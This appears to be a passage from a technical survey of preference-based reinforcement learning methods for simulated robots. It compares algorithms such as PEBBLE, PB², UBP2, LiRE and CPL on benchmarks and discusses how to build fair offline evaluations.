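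These teachers are still simple stand-ins for people. The Mistake teacher is as likely to prefer a fall to a good walk as to misrank two similar gaits. The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the units of the true reward, which differ between tasks, so a teacher with β = 1 may make few errors on one task and many on another. Each teacher has only one flaw, and none judges by segment regret.

### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

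The benchmark compares PEBBLE with PrefPPO, a reimplementation of the 2017 method that uses the newer policy gradient algorithm PPO. Both methods used PEBBLE's exploration phase and selected pairs for feedback on which their reward networks disagreed. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether SAC with relabelling learns better than PPO, and provides little evidence about the value of exploring first.

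PEBBLE did better in most environments, and by a wide margin on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which give wrong answers.

On the quadruped, ties and skipped pairs were more useful than the Oracle teacher's error-free answers. The Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the loss then pushes their predicted returns apart, whereas a tie pulls them together. With the Skip teacher, the model doesn't have to learn which of two failures was slightly less bad. This is a reason to let human labelers mark ties and skip pairs too.

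The researchers tried a standard remedy for wrong answers, training the network to give the chosen clip a probability of 95% instead of 100%. On the walker, with 500 comparisons and the Mistake teacher, this helped only marginally. The fixed target trains the network toward the same difference in return, about 2.9, on every pair, whether the clips show two similar gaits or a walk and a fall. By contrast, the correction that Christiano and colleagues described for random answers still allows the network to be certain about the person's real preference.

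### Which questions to ask, and when

*B-Pref* also compared ways of choosing questions, using PEBBLE on the quadruped with 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. The simplest method picks pairs at random. Another picks the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most. A third uses a single network and picks the pairs for which its predicted preference is closest to 50%. Coverage sampling picks pairs that differ as much as possible from each other, measured by the distance between the states in their clips, without using the networks' predictions. The last method first selects uncertain pairs, then uses coverage sampling to choose among them.

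Choosing pairs by disagreement or by closeness to 50% worked best. Coverage did no better than random choice and slowed the program down. With the Equal teacher, uncertain pairs were more often ties, but choosing them still led to agents that earned more reward. These results come from only one robot, though, and in 2017 and 2018 disagreement had not reliably beaten random choice on robots or games.

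How the questions were divided among the sessions apparently mattered less, although the 2017 tests had shown that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. PEBBLE asks the same number of questions in every session, whereas the 2017 method asked more at the beginning. The researchers also tried a decreasing schedule, which doubled the size of the first session, and an increasing one, which halved it. Neither brought a large gain on most tasks.

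### Choosing a whole batch of questions

Coverage may have failed in that test because distance between states is a poor measure of what an answer can teach. Two clips can look very different and still tell the learner nothing new about the reward. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure tied to the reward itself. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For each pair of trajectories, let x be the difference between their total features, with later steps discounted. The learner keeps a matrix

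V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …

with one term for each question it has asked. The determinant of V grows as the questions cover more directions in the space of features, and asking about a further pair x multiplies it by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. From a batch of candidates, the learner repeatedly takes the pair that increases the determinant most, a procedure known as D-optimal design.

Suppose there are two features, V starts as the identity matrix, and the batch contains four pairs, with differences (2, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Asking about each pair once would raise the determinant of V to 14, which is the learner's target. The learner first picks (2, 0) because it increases the determinant the most, multiplying it by 5. It then picks (0, 1), which doubles the determinant to 10, because repeating (2, 0) would multiply it by only 1.8. Asking about (2, 0) again then raises the determinant to 18, so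 the learner stops after three questions instead of four.

In this example the learner queries the same pair twice. That makes sense under the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer is drawn independently at random. But a person who sees the same two clips again may just give the same answer.

To obtain varied trajectories in the first place, the method adds random noise to its estimate of the reward weights, with more noise in directions that the answers have left uncertain. It trains one policy on the noisy reward and compares its runs with those of a policy trained on the plain estimate. This avoids the search over all policies that makes the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues computationally infeasible. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the total regret after T rounds is at most

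Õ(√(κd³T))

where κ is again the factor that becomes large when the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat. Compared with the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, Õ(κd√T), this is worse by a factor of √d but better by a factor of √κ. If scores can reach 10, the contribution of κ falls from about 22,000 to about 150. The proof assumes that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

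The learner waits until its new trajectories would increase the determinant by a fixed factor, then asks a batch of questions, which several people can answer at once. PEBBLE's feedback sessions already allow such batches in practice. The newer method adds a proof that waiting increases regret by only a constant factor.

The experiments are much more limited in scope than the theory. Over ten runs on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the method did about as well as PPO with the true reward. It used fewer questions than its simpler variants, which used at most 150, while PPO received almost five million true rewards. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared it only with its own variants and PPO, so these results don't show how it compares with PEBBLE or QPA.

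### Several agents instead of one

A method can only get feedback on behaviour that the agent produces, however well it chooses among the clips. An agent that maximises the current reward tends to repeat itself, and its clips become hard to tell apart. Akrour's group dealt with this in 2011 by giving a robot a bonus for novel runs. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) first show that an ensemble of reward networks doesn't solve the problem. They trained three agents, each on its own network. The networks soon became so similar that the agents did too, and the three agents together performed much like QPA, which doesn't measure uncertainty. This also casts some doubt on using disagreement between networks to measure the learner's uncertainty.

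PB² keeps three agents but gives them one shared reward model. The first agent, called the anchor, maximises the learned reward and nothing else. The other two also receive a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network looks at a state and guesses which agent produced it, and agent i trains on

r̂(s, a) + λ ln q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is the probability that the network assigns to agent i. If the network is 90% sure that a state came from agent 2, the logarithm is −0.11. If it has no idea, the probability is one third and the logarithm is −1.10. Agent 2 thus gains by going where the others don't. (In practice, PB² also rescales and limits this bonus.)

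An agent receives the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't earn the bonus through odd, useless behavior. After each feedback session, the two agents copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus stays off for about 5,000 steps so that they can adjust to the new reward. The teacher compares clips from different agents.

The simulated teacher in these tests answers at random when the returns of two clips differ by less than a fraction ε of the larger return. PB² and QPA did about equally well on four walking and running tasks when ε was 0, but differences appeared when ε was 0.1. On the walker, with 100 comparisons and ten runs, PB² then reached a return of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. The tests also included RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus where reward networks disagree, and RIME, which is designed to detect wrong answers.

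This kind of noise particularly favors PB². Once a single agent walks steadily, most of its clips have returns within 10% of each other, and the teacher picks between them at random. Driss and colleagues describe this teacher as the Equal teacher of *B-Pref*, but the *B-Pref* teacher declares close pairs tied, and PEBBLE learned well from it. Letting the teacher declare ties might therefore remove much of the problem that PB² solves with extra agents.

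They also tested the methods with very few comparisons on two navigation tasks, an open square and a maze. The table shows average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Square, 4 comparisons | Square, 10 comparisons | Maze, 8 comparisons | Maze, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −127 | 19 | 146 |
| QPA | −406 | −112 | 31 | 111 |
| PEBBLE | −324 | −165 | 33 | 98 |
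| RUNE | −360 | −147 | 36 | 90 |
| Three agents with separate reward networks | −321 | −116 | 30 | 107 |

In the square, PB² clearly leads after 4 comparisons, but QPA is ahead after 10. In the maze, PB² is last after 8 comparisons and first after 20. In one example, QPA kept returning to a corner that had looked promising after the first answers, while one of the three PB² agents found the way to the goal and the other two then followed the shared reward model there. But the results vary a great deal between runs. In the square, PB² even did worse with 8 comparisons than with 6, which is hard to explain except by chance.

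### Planning before acting

PEBBLE and its descendants learn by trying actions out. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent also learn a model of how its actions change the world, so that it can compare plans before carrying one out. For a plan of H steps, the agent calculates

score = Σ γᵗ (r̂ₜ + λ_r u_r + λ_d u_d) + γᴴ (Q̂ + λ_q u_q)

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t and Q̂ is the predicted return after the plan ends. The terms u_r, u_d and u_q measure how uncertain the agent is about the reward, the effects of its actions and the later return. Because they count in a plan's favour, the agent is drawn to plans that would either pay well or teach it something. It samples 512 sequences of actions, refines them six times, takes the first action of the result and then plans again. Once the feedback budget is spent, it stops planning and follows an ordinary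 policy that it has trained in the meantime.

UBP2 scores each pair of clips by taking every reward network's probability that the first clip wins, then adding the mean of these probabilities to their standard deviation. The teacher compares the pairs with the highest scores. Unlike choosing pairs on which the networks disagree, this rule can prefer a pair whose answer is almost certain. For example, if three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance, the pair scores 0.83, but if all three give it 99%, the pair scores 0.99. The rule still helped in the tests, where replacing it lowered the average success rate from 76.1% to 69.3%.

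Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks with 500 to 10,000 comparisons. The other methods were RUNE; MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well it helps the agent learn to predict returns; and a version of UBP2 that plans but ignores uncertainty. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the tasks and the average of all ten. Each rate is an average over all of training, so it depends on how quickly a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

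| Task | Comparisons | UBP2 | Planning without uncertainty | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee machine's button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Use a hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
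| Average of ten tasks | – | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

Planning alone added little on average, since the version of UBP2 without uncertainty scored only 1 to 2 points more than RUNE and MRN. Most of the gain came from using uncertainty about the effects of actions. Removing that term lowered the average to 69.8%, while removing the term for uncertainty about the reward lowered it by less than a point, to 75.5%. UBP2's advantage therefore comes more from exploring the physical task well than from learning more about what the teacher wants.

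The results also depend on how far ahead the agent plans, which the researchers chose separately for each task. They used 7 steps for sweeping, but with 11, UBP2 would have succeeded only 15% of the time, far behind RUNE. UBP2's advantage may not extend to camera images. In a test with images, it learned to walk better than the methods without planning, but those methods did better at making the cheetah run.

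### Which baselines are still standard

PEBBLE is still the most common baseline. Kharyal and colleagues (2026) tested R4 against PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, and Driss and colleagues used PEBBLE, QPA, RUNE and RIME. UBP2 was not tested against PEBBLE, but it was tested against RUNE and MRN, which both build on PEBBLE. None of these comparisons include PrefPPO. It is still useful for showing what an on-policy method can do, but beating it is no longer a strong result. A new online method should be compared with at least PEBBLE and QPA, and on robot-arm tasks with RUNE or MRN as well. The published evidence doesn't rank UBP2, PB² and R4, because they were not tested against one another.

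Nor can a reader work out the order by comparing scores across papers.

| Source | Tasks | Comparisons | Simulated teacher | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref* | Two walking, two robot-arm | 500–2,000 and 10,000–20,000 | Six types | 10 |
| Driss and colleagues | Four walking or running, two navigation | 100–1,000 and 4–20 | Perfect, or random on close pairs | 10 and 5 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Pole on a cart | Up to 150 | Based on the true reward | 10 |
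| Nabail and colleagues | Ten robot-arm | 500–10,000 | Based on the true reward | 5–15 |

The papers differ most in how many comparisons they allow. For the walker, Driss and colleagues allowed 100, a fifth of the smallest number in *B-Pref*. They left out robot-arm tasks because these often need 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, which they consider unrealistic to ask of people. Nabail and colleagues used only robot-arm tasks in their main tests and allowed up to 10,000 comparisons.

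Results for the same method on the same task can differ considerably between studies. On the walker task, QPA outscored PEBBLE by 381 points in tests by Kharyal and colleagues, where the teacher made no mistakes, but by only about 50 in tests by Driss and colleagues, where the teacher answered at random on close pairs. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of that difference is due to the teacher.

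Comparisons within one paper are safer, as long as all the methods are set up with equal care. Driss and colleagues ran the official code for PEBBLE, RUNE and QPA and gave PB² the same network designs as QPA. They set the strength of PB²'s bonus once for the walking and running tasks and once for the navigation tasks. SURF kept PEBBLE's settings but used a different confidence threshold on some tasks. *B-Pref* did the most tuning, adjusting every method separately for every task.

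Such tuning lets the methods be compared fairly, but it makes all of them look better than they would in use. In a benchmark, researchers can use the true reward to find the settings that work best. Someone who relies on human comparisons because she can't write a reward would have to judge the results of each setting herself, and the feedback budgets in these papers don't count that work.

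## What must a method trained on recorded trajectories beat?

Researchers often test offline methods, which learn only from recorded trajectories, on D4RL, a public collection of runs by simulated robots and other agents. They hide the true reward, learn a replacement from comparisons, and train a policy on the recordings using the learned reward. If that policy does about as well as one trained on the true reward, that does not necessarily mean the learned reward is good.

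Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. They replaced the reward at every step with the same uninformative value, either zero or the dataset's average reward. On many datasets the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes better.

The table shows the true return, averaged over three runs, of policies trained with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a standard offline algorithm. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained agent and "expert" recordings from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" recordings contain everything an agent did while learning.

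| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
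| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

To find datasets that do test reward learning, Shin and colleagues calculate

loss = (T − best) / (T − worst)

where T is the score with the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the other three scores. The loss counts as zero if "best" exceeds T. It is 87% for the small maze and zero for the medium hopper recordings. With a threshold of 20%, only five of 17 datasets qualify: the two mazes, the merging traffic, the random HalfCheetah recordings and one robot kitchen. The last two are borderline. HalfCheetah's loss is almost exactly 20%, and in the kitchen the true reward and the zero reward both score 0.3 after rounding.

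Shin and colleagues also conclude that expert recordings make reward learning unnecessary. Their HalfCheetah results are weak evidence for this, because AWR did far worse with expert recordings than with medium ones even when it had the true reward.

### Learning a reward from recordings

Their own method, offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), asks for comparisons between clips taken from the recordings. It trains several reward networks with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and chooses the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. It then labels every recorded step with the predicted reward and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labeled data.

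On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, OPRL scored 93.5 in the small maze after 10 comparisons and 93.6 on the medium hopper recordings. Training on a constant reward equal to the average scored about 13 in the maze and about 104 on the hopper, so only the maze result shows that OPRL learned something useful.

Choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five selected datasets. The paper concludes that it did so on all five, but its results for merging traffic are 89.0 for disagreement and 110.1 for random pairs. The answers in these tests came from the true reward.

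Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that could not be learned from a constant reward. One dataset contains 1,000 runs, each 200 steps long, of a cart and pole under random control. OPRL used these same recordings to train one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it counter-clockwise. The second policy spun the pole counter-clockwise for an average of 190 steps per run, compared with 72 in the recordings. A policy for balancing the pole kept it upright and in view for 111 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings.

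In another task, a ball learned to circle an open maze although no recording contained a full circle. The learned reward applies to single steps, so the offline algorithm could join pieces of different recordings. Six people each taught this behaviour by answering 100 questions. In the medium maze, their answers led to scores of up to 122.6, close to the 134.6 reached with the true reward.

### Why the reward can matter so little

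For AWR, part of the explanation is simple. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ ln π(a|s) × exp((R − V(s)) / c)

over all recorded steps, where R is the return that followed in the recording, V(s) is the return AWR expects from state s, and c is a constant. The policy therefore imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and AWR simply copies the recordings.

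Unlike a zero reward, a positive constant reward gives longer runs higher returns, so AWR favours runs in which the robot stayed on its feet. This would explain why, on the random hopper recordings, the average reward works as well as the true one while zero works badly. HalfCheetah's runs all have the same length, and the two constants give similar results on its random and medium recordings.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On the hopper, the resulting policies often did much better than both the recorded behaviour and a direct copy of it, so copying can't explain the results. Some beat policies trained on the true reward.

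Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. An offline algorithm can't test what would happen outside its recordings, so it assigns low values to outcomes they don't cover. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The lowest possible value is then −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the reversed reward is −0.5 for each step of hopping, hopping forever is worth −50. The researchers removed the steps that ended in a fall, so the recordings don't show what follows one, and a fully pessimistic algorithm values the state after a fall at −100. The agent therefore keeps hopping, even though its reward penalises it.

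They call this tendency the survival instinct. Under certain conditions, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise the return under the given reward, subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions

The reward only decides among policies that stay within the recordings. If all of those are good, almost any reward will do.

Recordings have this property if an expert made all of them. They may also have it if bad runs end early, as with robots that fall. Even recordings of tasks with a goal can have it, because their format treats a success as lasting forever but cuts off a failed attempt at a time limit.

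The effect largely disappears when the recordings contain many ways to survive. HalfCheetah's runs never end early, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behaviour, except on the expert recordings, where that behaviour was already good. On the medium-replay recordings of the hopper and the walker, which come from many different policies, training with the true reward generally helped.

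This last result differs from that of Shin and colleagues, who found that a constant reward did as well as the true reward on the hopper's medium-replay recordings. AWR may have made less use of the true reward than Li and colleagues' algorithms did. In any case, how much the reward matters on a dataset depends partly on the algorithm.

More varied recordings therefore allow a better policy if the reward is right, but leave the agent less protected if the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that if the recordings are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

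They propose measuring how much a dataset helps regardless of the reward:

bias = J* / (J* − J_wrong)

Here J* is the best achievable return and J_wrong is the lowest true return among policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and J_wrong is 80, the bias is 5. If J_wrong is 10, the bias is 1.1, and a good result is much better evidence that the reward is good.

### Recordings that need a good reward

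Choi and colleagues, who developed the ranked-list method LiRE, built new datasets to address this problem. For eight robot-arm tasks, they trained agents online with the true reward until about half of the attempts succeeded, and recorded everything the agents did along the way. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded in an average of 86.1% of attempts with the true reward, 10.3% with zero rewards, 9.4% with random rewards and 0.3% with reversed rewards.

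The table shows success rates in per cent with 500 comparisons from a simulated teacher, averaged over six runs. The plain method (the standard recipe), the Preference Transformer and LiRE all train their policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates values from recorded actions only. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) fit no separate reward model.

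| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Plain method | Preference Transformer | IPL | DPPO | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88.3 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 67.2 |
| The same, with a wall in the way | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 79.1 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 51.5 |
| Turn a dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 31.5 | 26.7 | 79.1 |
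| Sweep an object away | 98.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 27.2 | 10.5 | 77.5 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 49.1 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 19.0 | 35.9 | 99.4 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 31.2 | 10.1 | 95.7 |
| Average | 86.1 | 10.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 23.8 | 15.2 | 74.8 |

Apart from LiRE, the more elaborate methods in the table don't beat the plain one overall. The Preference Transformer beats it on four tasks and loses on four. IPL beats it on three tasks, and DPPO on one, by less than a point. The same holds with twice as many comparisons, when the plain method averages 43.8, the Preference Transformer 38.7, IPL 29.9 and DPPO 15.8.

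The plain method isn't strong either. It did worse than a reward of zero in both button tasks, and no better in sweeping an object into a target. Without that comparison, a reader might take its 24.8% in the sweeping task as a sign that it had partly learned the goal.

The plain method did poorly partly because its reward network was trained too little. The reward networks were trained for 300 passes through the comparisons. With 5,000 passes, the plain method's average rises from 40.4% to 56.7%, well above what the Preference Transformer, IPL and DPPO reached in the main test. Choi and colleagues report the longer training only for the plain method and LiRE, so the others might have improved too. They ran IPL and DPPO with settings that the methods' inventors had chosen for other datasets, which may also have lowered those two methods' scores.

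LiRE's own advantage comes from two changes to the plain method. Replacing the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the returns themselves raises the result from 40.4% to 53.7%. Using ranked lists alone raises it to 45.9%, and making both changes raises it to 74.8%. With longer training, LiRE with the standard exponentials also reaches about 75%, so the lists are still valuable when the reward network has had enough training.

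The ranking of the methods also depends on the recordings. Choi and colleagues made a second set of recordings from a mixture of expert, noisy and random behaviour. On this set, DPPO closed the box in 41% of attempts, compared with 25% for LiRE and 15% for the plain method. But DPPO swept an object away in 12% of attempts, compared with 43% for the plain method.

### Doing without a reward model

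The standard recipe first trains a reward model, which may be wrong, and then runs reinforcement learning, which is often unstable. The case for methods like IPL and DPPO is that they learn behaviour directly from the comparisons, so they have fewer parts to train and tune.

IPL learns Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Since this equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s′), a given Q implies this reward:

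r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. IPL puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a separate network's output, so the comparisons train Q itself.

If Q is 10, the next state's value is 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 8.91 = 1.09. The subtraction is sensitive to errors, and an error of only 5% in Q would change this reward by almost half. IPL still has to learn values and still assumes that people judge clips by summed reward.

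DPPO doesn't use values at all. It scores a clip by how close the policy's actions are to the recorded ones. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, give the score of each step as

−E‖a − aₜ‖

where aₜ is the recorded action and a is an action the policy would choose in the same state. The sums of these scores replace the returns in the Bradley–Terry formula.

For example, two one-step clips might start in the same state, with a motor command of 0.8 in the clip the person preferred and 0.2 in the other. A policy that outputs 0.5 is equally far from both, so the formula gives a probability of 50%. If training moves the output to 0.7, the distances become 0.1 and 0.5, and the probability rises to 60%.

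This is easy to compute, but distance is a crude measure because a small change in a command may make a robot fall at one moment and have no effect at another. The update also pushes the policy away from every action in a rejected clip, including the good ones.

### From regret to a policy

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also learns a policy directly, but assumes that people judge clips by segment regret. CPL avoids the demanding search for the best possible behaviour that computing regret normally requires.

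Define the advantage of an action as A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is its regret with the sign reversed. CPL uses a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for unpredictable actions, with weight α. In that version the best policy satisfies

π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

so A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s). An action's advantage is therefore just the logarithm of its probability under the best policy, multiplied by α. Substituting this into the regret model gives

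P(A) = exp(α Σ_A γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)) / (exp(α Σ_A γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)) + exp(α Σ_B γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)))

where Σ_A and Σ_B are sums over the steps of the two clips. CPL adjusts π until this formula predicts people's answers as well as possible. It doesn't need a reward, a value function or a simulator.

Suppose α and γ are 1, and each clip has two steps. The policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the actions in the preferred clip, and 0.5 and 0.1 to those in the other. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.2 and 0.05, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. Training raises the preferred clip's product relative to the other's.

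CPL also avoids the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in a learned reward, because adding a constant to every log-probability in a state would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy when it has unlimited answers from a judge who follows the regret formula.

With a limited number of answers, many policies fit equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no recording. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy in the example gives more probability to recorded actions in general, doubling both products to 0.4 and 0.1. The original formula still gives 80%, but with λ = ½ the predicted probability rises from 47% to 56%, so training now favours policies that stay close to the recordings.

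### How well CPL works

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. They mainly compared it with training a reward model and then applying IQL. With 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the agent received positions and similar readings. With camera images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the reward model with IQL.

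CPL's lead tended to be larger when the simulated teacher compared every possible pair among 2,500 clips. That is about 3.1 million comparisons, more than people could supply for one robot task. The teacher also judged by regret, as CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret-based comparisons should help the reward model too, because it then learns something close to the advantage function, which is an easy reward to learn from.

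They also used the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for the Preference Transformer, with 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset.

| Recordings | Reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

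CPL has a clear lead on one dataset and is far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers for the walker's medium-replay recordings don't follow the regret model, because a single person gave them according to a rule planned in advance. Because there were so few answers, they also trained a separate model to predict preferences between whole clips and used its predictions as additional comparisons. CPL then had no reward model but still depended on a learned model of the judge. All four datasets come from D4RL's hopper and walker, where a high score alone is weak evidence of what a method learned from people.

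### Taking account of who made the recording

Cho and colleagues object that CPL measures the wrong kind of regret. Q*(s, a) is the value of action a if the agent acts perfectly afterward, but the recorded agent may not have done so. Suppose a clumsy walker leans forward to begin a long stride and then trips. If a person rejects the clip, CPL lowers the probability of both the lean and the mistakes that followed, even though a skilled walker could have completed the stride.

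Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) replaces Q* with Qᵖ, the expected return if the policy p that made the recording carries on after action a. The negative regret of a step then becomes

Qᵖ(s, a) − V*(s) = α [ln π*(a|s) − D(p, π*)]

where D adds up how much p differs from the best policy in the states that p is expected to visit afterwards, with later states discounted. The difference between two policies in a state is their KL divergence. In practice, Cho and colleagues estimate D from the next few steps of the same clip. If they look zero steps ahead, PPL reduces to CPL.

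PPL requires data on which policy made each clip and how likely that policy was to take each action. This data is easy to get when a program made the clips, but often impossible to get for existing recordings. Without it, researchers can assume that each recorded action was the only one its policy would have taken. This assumption reduced performance only slightly when all the clips came from similar policies, but much more when they came from a mixture.

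Before running new tests, Cho and colleagues tried to reproduce CPL's published results with its official code and data. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Task | Every pair: published | Every pair: reproduced | 10,000 comparisons: published | 10,000 comparisons: reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 80.0 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 69.1 |
| Press a button | 24.5 | 24.9 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
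| Open a door | 80.0 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| Open a drawer | 83.6 | 87.6 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Slide a plate | 61.1 | 45.3 | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 70.4 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

Most of the figures are close. Both figures for the plate task are about 15 points lower, and the figure for bin picking with fewer comparisons is 14 points lower, although its runs varied widely. PPL averaged 65% and 63% on these datasets, about the same as the reproduced CPL's 64% and 62%.

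The results changed on datasets that Cho and colleagues made themselves. The table shows averages over the same six tasks. The simplest competing method first trains a policy to imitate all the clips, then trains it to imitate only the preferred ones.

| Recordings | Comparisons | Imitation | Reward model and IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with 50% success | Every pair | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
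| Policies with 50% success | One per clip | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixture of 20% and 50% success | Every pair | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixture of 20% and 50% success | One per clip | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

Across the 24 combinations of task and dataset, CPL did worse than imitation in 21 and worse than the reward model in 23. Cho and colleagues kept the steps after a success, which CPL's inventors had cut out, and may have used a simulated teacher that made more errors. CPL's earlier advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the recordings and labels.

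PPL has the highest average in every row, but it beats the reward model in only 14 of the 24 combinations, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms other methods is too strong. PPL also received information about the recorded policies that the other methods did not.

The evidence so far favours direct methods more for their speed and small size than for their results. A reward model can score every recorded step, including those in clips that nobody judged, and a value function can then connect steps from different recordings, as in the circling task. These comparisons between methods can hide that advantage. CPL learns from unjudged clips only if another model supplies comparisons for them.

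### What a fair test requires

A fair test first checks whether the learned reward beats a constant reward when the same offline algorithm is run on the same recordings. Li and colleagues also recommend random and reversed rewards as baselines. Runs must end the same way in every condition, because otherwise the algorithm can learn from a constant reward that longer runs are better. For methods that imitate recorded actions, copying the preferred clips is another useful baseline. CPL often performed worse than this baseline in the tests by Cho and colleagues.

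The same algorithm with the true reward then provides a ceiling. If the floor is close to it, the dataset can't show whether a learned reward is good. Otherwise, a method's result can be expressed as

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Applied to the averages over Choi and colleagues' eight tasks, this gives 40% for the plain method and the Preference Transformer, 18% for IPL, 6% for DPPO and 85% for LiRE. A method can exceed the ceiling, as LiRE did in the button task with a wall, where it succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 56% for the true reward.

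The plain baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Longer training alone raised the baseline from 40% to 61% on this scale, so a new method at 50% would look like an improvement only if compared with the baseline that had less training.

Tests also have to match the methods' budgets on more than the number of comparisons. For the same number of comparisons, LiRE's teacher sees far fewer clips than a teacher who judges separate pairs. The tests with every pair use only 2,500 clips but require 3.1 million answers. Knowledge of which policy made each clip is another resource, and a test should either give it to every method that can use it or report results without it.

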